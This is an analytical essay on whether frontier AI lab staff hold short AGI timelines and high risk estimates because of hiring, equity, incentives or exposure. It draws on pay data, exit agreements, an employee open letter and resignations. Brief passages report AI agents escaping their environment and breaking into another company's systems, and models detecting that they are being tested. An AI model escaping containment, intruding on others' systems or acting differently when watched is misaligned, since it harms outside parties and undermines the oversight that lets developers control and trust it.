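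OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, plus a stake in start-ups, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab. Someone who thought AGI was a fantasy would have had little reason to turn Facebook down. But the founders soon used pay as well as belief to keep people, and the day after the launch, worried about counter-offers from DeepMind, they raised everyone's salary by $100,000. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that when OpenAI lost people, it was "pretty much only on comp".

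Personal networks also helped spread the founders' views. Most of Anthropic's early employees had worked together before, and Dario Amodei said they had known each other's thinking about AI safety for years. Some of the ideas came from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who are interested in how to reason better. These overlapping communities had discussed AI risk long before most academics did. "Friendly" AI, the phrase Sutskever used in 2017, is a rationalist term. By March 2019, OpenAI's board included Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who had co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

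80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board, including some that are not in safety. It argues that working at a lab can be the best career step for some of its readers. People who find a job this way are much more likely than the average engineer to have heard the case for AI risk before applying. That may give them an advantage in Anthropic's culture interview.

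Recruitment can also filter out worried people. One OpenAI employee has written that many people concerned about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. If so, OpenAI may still attract people who expect AGI soon while losing those who think it will be dangerous. Its staff would then have short timelines but fairly ordinary risk estimates, which is close to the popular picture of lab employees.

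### Why researchers say they work there

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs, usually for an hour and always off the record. She told Qureshi in June 2026 that their motives were mixed. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others think someone will build it whatever they do, much as Altman told Musk in 2015. Some want to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people who can no longer earn a living. A researcher with this last motive expects powerful AI but may not share the founders' mission.

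Sun also met a few influential people in AI who didn't care whether humans stay in control, or would rather they didn't. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys" (humans) would still be running things. She doesn't think this view is common in the labs. In her experience, the low status of the label "doomer" also discourages young people from safety work, although technical safety research is less affected because pioneers such as Hinton have warned about the risks.

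When Sun asked her interviewees what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea, and said there might not be many jobs left. Since their reasons for joining varied so much, they may have come to this view at work or from each other, which would be exposure. But Sun spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, gives no count of her interviews, and didn't record what anyone had expected before they were hired.

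Belief may have little to do with why many employees work at these labs. The same OpenAI employee wrote that for most people, work is just a job. They avoid projects they think are doomed and like working on trendy things, but they also care about money, pleasant colleagues and their families. Few have strong opinions about where the technology is going. A founder's conviction could still determine what such people build without much affecting what they think.

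### From founders to thousands of staff

Founding beliefs probably explain the views of leaders and early staff much better than those of recent recruits, because the labs have grown so fast. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017 and about 100 in March 2019. Even if all 100 had stayed, they would make up only 2% of a company of 5,000. The OpenAI employee estimated that its staff had roughly doubled every year. At that rate, at least half the people at the end of each year have been there for less than twelve months. Many arrive in groups from companies such as Google and Amazon, bringing those companies' cultures with them. Hiring only believers would make it much harder to grow this fast.

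The founders may look wiser in hindsight than they were. People remember Legg, Sutskever and Amodei because their labs succeeded. Others may have been just as sure of a different route to AGI, worked on it for as long and failed, but few people now read what they wrote at the time. The founders' early confidence shows that they held their beliefs before they built their labs, but it is poor evidence that confident believers are usually right.

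Meta's leaders, by contrast, doubted that AI was so dangerous. According to a reporter's message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that the idea of AI as a huge danger seemed "farfetched" to him, and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. He was responding to Musk's warnings, so he may have exaggerated, but LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, held a similar view for years. Meta and OpenAI also competed for the same people. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to joining OpenAI but worried about the large pay cut.

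If founders pass on their beliefs through hiring, Meta's researchers should give lower risk estimates than people who do the same work at Anthropic or DeepMind. If experience with large models matters more, the difference should be small among people who have trained models of similar size. The surveys can't test this because none of them reports answers by company.

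## The case that money and status shape the views

Shane Legg settled on his predicted date for AGI when working on the subject brought researchers little money and some ridicule, whereas most people now at frontier labs joined when the work could make them rich. Their pay, shares and reputation give them reasons to favour some opinions about AI over others. Professors and safety researchers also have incentives, which often favour different opinions.

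### Three ways money could act

Mara, the lab researcher from the earlier examples, says that AGI is three years away. If she says this only because it benefits her, we would expect her to give a later date in an anonymous survey and to change her public answer soon after she leaves the lab.

If a researcher has come to believe what it pays her to believe, she will probably predict the same date anonymously as in public and act on it, for example by keeping shares she could sell. The belief might also outlast the job, because she would remember the arguments that persuaded her and forget that she had wanted to be persuaded.

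Money can also change the average opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers live on grants. Half expect AGI in 10 years and half in 40, so the mean is 25 years. Funders prefer urgent work, so each year 95% of the first group keep their funding, but only 80% of the second do. After five years, about 39 of the first group and 16 of the second still have funding, and the mean among them has fallen to 19 years. This is selection by funders, so the average should shift again if their priorities change.

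The surveys give a weak hint that money mainly changes what people say in public, rather than what they believe. Chief executives' public forecasts are much earlier than most experts' dates, yet Murphy and colleagues found little difference between company employees and academics on their forecasting panel. If money had changed what industry researchers believe, the panel should have shown a gap. But chief executives differ from other researchers in many ways besides wealth, and few of the panelists worked at a frontier lab.

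### The size of the stakes

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the US to government records of their earnings. The table shows the annual pay needed to reach the top 1%, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | $1.55 million |

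Most researchers had far less at stake. Between 2011 and 2021, men who did AI research earned about $158,000 on average in industry and $93,000 in academia. Moving from a university to a company raised an AI researcher's earnings by 63% relative to those of similar people who moved between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the same move raised earnings by 23%.

These figures leave out much of what a frontier lab now pays. They end in 2021, cover every kind of company, and exclude unexercised options and gains on shares that staff have kept.

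Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 shows roughly how large that missing part can be. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other share awards. The listing price was $83, so each option was worth about $80 on paper. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the total at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

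The average overstates the typical stake because early hires own so much. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people, about half the staff, hold more than $10 million, and 600 hold more than $100 million. A typical stake is therefore probably closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

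Even with a stake that large, a junior researcher stands to make little money from any single statement. If an interview with Mara raised the share price by 0.001%, her $10 million would grow by $100. The same rise would add about $199,000 to a founder's stake, which Fore puts at about $19.9 billion, and a founder's words are much more likely to move the price. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but people can want money for a cause as much as for themselves. Mara is probably under more pressure from the people who decide on her promotion, and from her own wish to think well of the work that is making her rich, than from the share price.

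Owning shares can also correlate with beliefs about AI without money having changed anyone's mind. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported that Anthropic planned to let some employees sell shares. The $350 billion valuation was less than a quarter of the $1.5 trillion at which the company later listed. Employees who thought AI was a bubble had a good reason to sell, while those who expected rapid progress had a good reason to wait. If a survey now found that the richest employees had the shortest timelines, this could be partly because the doubters had sold.

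The gap that Grace described in 2015 is hard to attribute to pay. Her comparison used predictions made since 2000, and top salaries in industry rose sharply only in the 2010s. Nobody was offering AGI researchers $10 million in shares at the time, though they could still have wanted grants or the respect of other enthusiasts.

### Which way each group is pushed

Shares in a frontier lab are worth more if investors think AI will soon do much of the world's work, and less if they expect a catastrophe, a ban or a long pause. A shareholder therefore has a financial reason to believe in fast progress and manageable danger. Owning shares could help explain why lab staff have short timelines, but on its own it can't explain why some of them think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

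| Group | What rewards them | Likely push on timelines | Likely push on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities staff | Shares, promotion, the sense of doing historic work | Shorter | Lower |
| Safety staff at labs | Shares, and standing among safety researchers | Shorter | Unclear, because the two rewards conflict |
| Safety researchers outside labs | Grants, and standing among safety researchers | Shorter | Higher |
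| Academics | Publications, grants, standing, sometimes company money | Longer, although grants can reward bold promises | Unclear |

Safety researchers outside the labs earn far less than lab staff, but they may have just as strong an incentive to hold their views. A researcher at a non-profit whose donors fear a catastrophe would struggle to raise money if she decided that the danger was small. She would also lose her standing with most of her colleagues, and perhaps her career's purpose. Short timelines also help with fundraising, since few donors will rush to prevent a disaster that is decades away.

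Academics' lack of computing power gives them one incentive, unrelated to the evidence, to doubt that scaling is enough to produce AGI. A professor without a large cluster can contribute little if scaling is enough, but her papers could matter a great deal if AGI needs new ideas.

Academics can also earn money from companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs have made up a growing share of academics' income since about 2017, and the earnings records miss most consulting fees. A professor who advises an AI company two days a month may feel the incentives of both academia and industry.

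Nobody has measured how strongly any of these incentives affects researchers' views. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, industry researchers and academics gave the same median risk estimate, 5%. If equity strongly lowered estimates, the industry figure should have been lower. The result is only weak evidence against a large effect, though, because most of the industry researchers probably held no shares in a frontier lab.

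### "The AI Timelines Scam"

*The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, is the best-known case that incentives shorten timelines. Taylor argued that people who promise quick results get more funding, and that this biases estimates across the field even if many people in it believe what they say.

Her main example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that researchers would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union committed about €1.3 billion, although many people already considered the project a failure by 2013. Japan's earlier Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent about $400 million on a different approach to AI and also failed. It had made people in other countries fear falling behind. Taylor saw the same fear in claims that a safety-minded group must build AGI before someone less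 careful does. She added that people who made such claims often wanted to discuss strategy in private, where outsiders couldn't check their reasoning.

She also thought the field's treatment of critics protected short timelines. When the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks, said the networks couldn't reason, Yann LeCun told him to stop criticising without offering a practical alternative. Under that rule, nobody could say that one approach to AGI wouldn't work without first finding another.

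Readers raised good objections to Taylor's essay. One said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were professors. He thought he could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards *long* timelines, which would make the existence of hers little evidence of anything. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the opposite essay honestly.

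Other readers did supply material for it. One echoed Nils Nilsson's remark that AI researchers try hard to stay respectable, and added that many feared losing funding if another round of hype collapsed. LeCun was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off, so he was an unlikely defender of short timelines. Zachary Lipton, another professor Taylor had quoted against Marcus, said she had left out important context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor answered this kind of objection by saying that a habit of silencing critics could sustain belief in short timelines even if the people doing the silencing didn't share it.

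The essay establishes a motive, but it doesn't show how much the motive changed anyone's estimate, and a motive doesn't make an estimate wrong. Taylor ended with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, which she took as a sign that people were being duped. Those ten years end in 2029. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI arriving. Both companies profit from such talk, but OpenAI also announced that month that an unreleased model had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The executives surveyed in 2019 may have been closer to the truth than Taylor, even if their reasons were poor.

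### The charge that doom is marketing

Taylor's argument is about timelines. Other critics claim that warning of extinction is also profitable, which would push risk estimates in the opposite direction from the one shown in the table above.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of human extinction are promoting their own work as supremely important and worthy of vast investment. Technology critic Paris Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) similarly argues that stories of escaped AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power "criti-hype". He also complains that journalists repeat round numbers like 10% without asking how anyone arrived at them.

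A milder version of the argument allows that the warnings may be sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says only that they can also serve as a sales pitch. A researcher might be terrified of her company's next model and, by saying so, convince a bank to buy the current one.

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. If AI is as dangerous as a bioweapon, governments might allow only a few trusted companies to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford licences and audits that a start-up with ten employees could not.

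The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all of these stories clearly false. He gives three reasons:

- experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried
- company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies
- as a corporate plot, it would be a very stupid one.

For the first, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence that people can have high risk estimates without owning shares. It doesn't show that company leaders are sincere, since a claim can be both widely believed and useful to the person repeating it.

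His second reason applies better to some leaders than to others. Legg was warning about AI before DeepMind existed, when he had nothing to sell. Sam Altman's 2015 warning came months before he proposed the lab that became OpenAI, so it could have been part of the pitch. But he was proposing a non-profit, which would have been an unlikely way to get rich.

Statements by the leaders of large technology companies also count against the charge that talk of extinction is marketing. If such talk sold AI, these leaders should have joined in, but most played down the danger. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI showing up. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps profited most from AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Critics could answer that these companies already had products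 and customers to reassure, while a young lab that needs billions of dollars gains more from dramatic claims. That is plausible, but it limits the charge to a few companies at one stage of their growth.

In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on large models. In 2026, according to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. This opposition counts against the charge that the companies want to capture regulation, since they would presumably support some regulation if they did. But it also makes their public alarm look less sincere.

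### Speaking to the public and to investors

An employee at one frontier lab has argued that talk of existential risk follows the opposite pattern from the one we would expect if it were marketing. He says executives talk about the risk while their company is a small research group, then become quieter as commercial pressure grows. Lower-level employees, he says, keep talking about it, and customers and lawyers watch their words less closely.

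Altman fits the first half of this. In November 2023, he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best era ever. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Dario Amodei also shifted his emphasis that autumn, publishing a long essay on how much good AI could do. Both may have changed their minds as the technology developed, but the new emphasis also suited companies trying to attract business customers.

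That pattern broke in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Weeks later, his company, Anthropic, published its prospectus, the document that companies give to investors before selling shares. If commercial pressure made executives quiet, Anthropic's executives should have been unusually quiet that month.

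There was new evidence to be alarmed about, although critics can explain the alarm as publicity for the listing. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its own development. The incident suggested that OpenAI had lost control of its product, and a company that wanted to advertise its power could probably have found a better example.

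Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because its purpose is to sell shares. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Anthropic acknowledged some of its own people share this concern.

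The length is weak evidence of motive, because companies have to disclose serious risks and their lawyers would rather list too many than too few. The tone is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the document closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger quite a lot. In his reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei, by contrast, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

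If talk of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic should have emphasized it to investors. Its apparent restraint suggests that equity pushes risk estimates down, at least in what a company tells investors. But lawyers would have preferred cautious wording in any case, and Mowshowitz's reading is one person's judgement of tone. He also worries about AI risk, so he may be quick to call something an understatement.

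### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest known case of a lab using money to keep staff quiet became public in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, on the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. The agreement barred them for life from criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Getahun explains in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that staff who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

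One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead told him he couldn't take part in future share sales. The company was private, so staff had few other ways to turn their shares into money, and shares that can never be sold are worth almost nothing to their owner.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, although his signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' shares. The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people who signed couldn't know that it wouldn't.

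These agreements restricted only speech, and only criticism of OpenAI. A former employee who expected AGI in three years could say so freely, but if she added that OpenAI was unprepared for it, she might lose most of her savings. Public statements by former OpenAI staff before May 2024 therefore probably leaned towards short timelines without much alarm.

The agreements also made silence hard to interpret. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's project to control superhuman AI, resigned in February 2024. When people asked why, he answered "no comment". Any employee who had signed would have had reason to say that, whether contented or frightened.

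### What Kokotajlo's refusal shows

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the agreement and expected to forfeit shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take equity from people who had refused, so he may have lost less than he expected, but the expected loss is what matters for judging his sincerity.

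His refusal is very hard to explain by financial self-interest. He may have gained standing among safety researchers, but few people would give up that much money for it. His case also counts against the idea that owning shares always leads people to think well of their company. It doesn't show whether he was right about OpenAI, since people have made large sacrifices for false beliefs. Nor does it show where his belief came from, since he would have given up the same amount whether he arrived with it or formed it from what he saw at work.

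A few cases like his also can't show what other employees think. If five people at a company of 1,000 gave up a fortune over safety, the headlines would be the same whether the other 995 shared their fears but needed the money more, or thought the five were foolish.

Counting departures gives a larger sample but weaker evidence. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo says that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Some may have left for better pay or because a colleague had left, and anyone who moved to a rival lab may have lost little money.

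People in the other groups also speak against their interests, usually with less publicity. Bengio did so when he shortened his timeline in 2023, because as a professor he had good reason to hope that human-level AI would need new ideas from universities. A safety researcher who decides the danger is small and gives up her grant does the same, but she is unlikely to make the news, and nobody counts such cases to compare them with the resignations at the labs.

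## Safety and capabilities staff inside the same lab

Safety and capabilities staff at the same frontier lab share an employer, hold similar kinds of equity and can use much the same unreleased models, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between lab staff and professors. Nobody has published a survey that compares the two groups. The closest substitutes are a statement that more than 1,300 AI company employees signed in the summer of 2026 and a public exchange between Anthropic researchers that September. Both suggest that serious concern extends well beyond safety teams, but neither shows how much the two groups' risk estimates differ.

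### What a gap inside a lab would mean

Suppose a lab's safety staff give AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, on average, and its capabilities staff give 5%. Owning shares can't easily explain the gap, because people in both groups own them. Private test results can't explain it either if both groups have seen them. The likely remaining causes are that people who were already worried chose safety work, or that the two jobs draw people's attention to different evidence. A safety researcher might spend the week reading transcripts in which a model deceives its testers, while an engineer on the training team watches the model's error rate fall as planned.

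Colleagues in the same lab never have quite the same incentives or access. Safety staff gain standing among other safety researchers by taking the danger seriously, but that standing matters less to an engineer who makes training run faster. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased research model and restricted researchers' access to it after it helped break into another company's systems. Anyone who had studied the model before then knew things that colleagues could no longer check.

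If safety and capabilities staff gave the same estimate of AI risk, the most likely causes would be things common to the whole company, such as its hiring, its models or the value of its stock. The comparison wouldn't help to distinguish between these causes.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, and Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

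The list of signers had 867 named and 267 anonymous people that day, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By August 2, the total was 1,324, according to Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signers included OpenAI's head of safety and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, but also people who direct capabilities work, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer.

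On the first evening, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, using headcounts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough. The Google headcount evidently covers only Google DeepMind, but the signers came from across Google, including its cloud business, so the share at DeepMind was probably below 1.9%. The headcounts also include sales staff and recruiters, a few of whom signed.

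Still, small errors in headcount can't explain such a large difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic may have hired more people who were already worried, as we might expect from its culture interview. But its chief executive and several co-founders signed, and the company had called in June for tools of this kind, so employees who signed were agreeing with their employer. The organisers may also have had more contacts there.

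### Signers by job

The job titles on the list allow only a crude comparison of roles. About 40 of the named signers had titles in safety, alignment or closely related work, and about 30 had titles in model training or other capabilities work. At least seven of those 30 had "pretraining" in their titles, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If capabilities staff outnumber safety staff by ten to one, safety staff were about 13 times as likely to sign by these counts.

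That ratio could easily be far too high, because the other 800 or so named signers gave a generic title, a job outside both groups or no title. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, appears as a "Member of Technical Staff". The safety researchers Jan Leike and Samuel Marks appear with no title. If 200 of these 800 build models and another 40 work on safety, the ratio falls from 13 to about 3.5.

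The comments from 70 signers are more revealing. People who build models often wrote about the speed of AI progress. Joseph said the models did more of his team's work every month, and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Geoff Penington, who used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder.

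Safety staff more often wrote about whether their own methods would keep up. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said safety teams already had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and would eventually face problems that needed more time. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

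We would expect this if each job draws attention to different evidence. But the pattern is loose, and it comes from the small minority who chose to comment.

A few comments also suggest that working with the models changed people's expectations. Matthew Rahtz had evaluated AI capabilities at Google for three years and still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her no matter how often she updated her predictions. Selection doesn't explain this well, since someone who joined because they expected rapid progress would have had little reason to be surprised. But much of the progress was public, so a professor might have been just as surprised.

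### How little a signature reveals

The statement contains no probability or date, so people who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or at 50% could sign it. Some signatories don't have safety jobs. One of them, Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed although he thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Another, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, signed because she considers it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it.

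The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports similar disagreements among researchers. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately kept the wording ambiguous to attract more signers, and he approves.

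Signing was also fairly safe for many people. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within about a day. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. An ambitious employee could have signed to please the boss. But nearly a quarter of the early signers withheld their names, so some people evidently still saw a risk in signing.

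In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) rejects the idea that signers had hidden motives. He is a software engineer at Google who signed because he agreed with the text, and he believes everyone he knows on the list was sincere. But he can vouch for only a few people, and incentives could have shaped even their sincere beliefs.

The timing makes it even harder to attribute the signatures to private information. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only a week earlier, and everyone could read about it, whatever their job. Concern about automated research was older, however. When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, some of them academics, 20 already considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The proportion among all researchers was probably lower, since many of the 25 already worked on related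 topics.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is a useful case because he wasn't on a safety team. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that he was on Anthropic's pretraining team. He had also signed the July statement. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private.

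Two people who lead safety research at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

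Coxon, a capabilities researcher, and three safety researchers at the same lab broadly agreed about the danger. This is good evidence that a person can train models and be very worried, but it doesn't establish whether that is typical. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post, particularly just before a stock market listing. And because his three supporters all work on safety, their replies are weak evidence of what his colleagues in pretraining thought.

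Hubinger considers today's models low risk and is worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's estimate with the median 10% chance that machine learning researchers gave in 2022 to humans losing control of AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. But the 2022 question had no ten-year limit and didn't require everyone to die, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the comparison suggests.

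Money probably did not motivate Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wanted would probably have made them worth less, even if warnings of doom might raise their value by impressing investors, as some critics claim.

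The source of his fear is harder to identify. He told Axios that models that detect they are being tested had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact" of his work, which suggests exposure. But he didn't say how worried he had been three years earlier, and he had recently moved to the lab best known for its concern about safety, so much of his worry may predate the move.

Coxon, who did similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but felt trapped in a race. Together with the signing rates, this suggests that the employer may matter as much as the role. Both labs train frontier models, so experience with large models in general can't explain a difference between them, but hiring and company culture could. Coxon's impression of Anthropic rests on only four months, though,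 and he was criticising both companies when he gave it.

### Why senior staff might worry more

Marks also wrote that, as a general rule, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no numbers, and a safety lead may hear more about danger from senior colleagues than other employees do. The signatures loosely fit his remark. About 4% of all staff at the three companies had signed by the first evening, and Mowshowitz notes that the proportion was much higher among the best-known people, though he also thinks the organisers focused on recruiting senior people.

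If Marks is right, all three explanations can account for it.

Senior staff may know more because they can see results from several teams, hear about incidents early and discuss with other leaders what the next model may be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios reported. If people learn how serious the stakes are by doing senior jobs, an engineer's risk estimate should rise after a promotion that gives her access to more information.

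Selection could produce the same pattern if people who joined at different times already held different views. Early employees chose a small lab with an unusual mission, and many of them now run it. If a lab has 100 early hires who put the risk at 20% and 900 recent hires who put it at 5%, the early hires will give higher estimates than the recent ones even if nobody ever changes their mind.

| | Early hires | Recent hires | Average risk estimate |
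|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 60 | 40 | 14% |
| Junior staff | 40 | 860 | 5.7% |

The senior staff appear more than twice as worried, although seniority had no effect on anyone's level of worry. Comparing only people who joined in the same year would make the difference disappear. If a difference remained in that comparison, exposure or promotion would be a better explanation.

Incentives explain these accounts least well. Senior employees usually own the most equity, so they should be the least worried if owning shares reduces worry. Marks's remark therefore counts against a strong effect of that kind. Executives might gain from exaggerating the danger, but then they should sound more worried in public than in private, whereas Coxon describes people who sound calm in public and frightened in private.

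Status could still play a part. At a company whose stated mission is safety, someone who talks seriously about extinction may seem more like a leader and win promotion. Senior people can also speak frankly with less risk, while a new engineer might keep her fears to herself. In that case, Marks would have noticed a difference in what people say rather than in what they believe.

One reader of *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* was baffled that lab leaders keep saying AI could cause extinction while many of their employees apparently don't take this seriously, even though they work together and see the same evidence. Another reader found this normal, because leaders of any company struggle to make staff believe or care about specific things. If that is true, hearing about the risks from a boss is a fairly weak form of exposure.

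Worried leaders don't necessarily stop building. Pachocki favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, but Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Many leaders think a less careful rival would carry on without them, so continuing to build is weak evidence that a leader isn't afraid.

### Safety researchers by employer in 2021

Older evidence also suggests that people in similar jobs can hold very different views depending on where they work. In May 2021, an employee of the non-profit MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

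| Respondents' employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Not stated | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone who answered | 40% | 30% |

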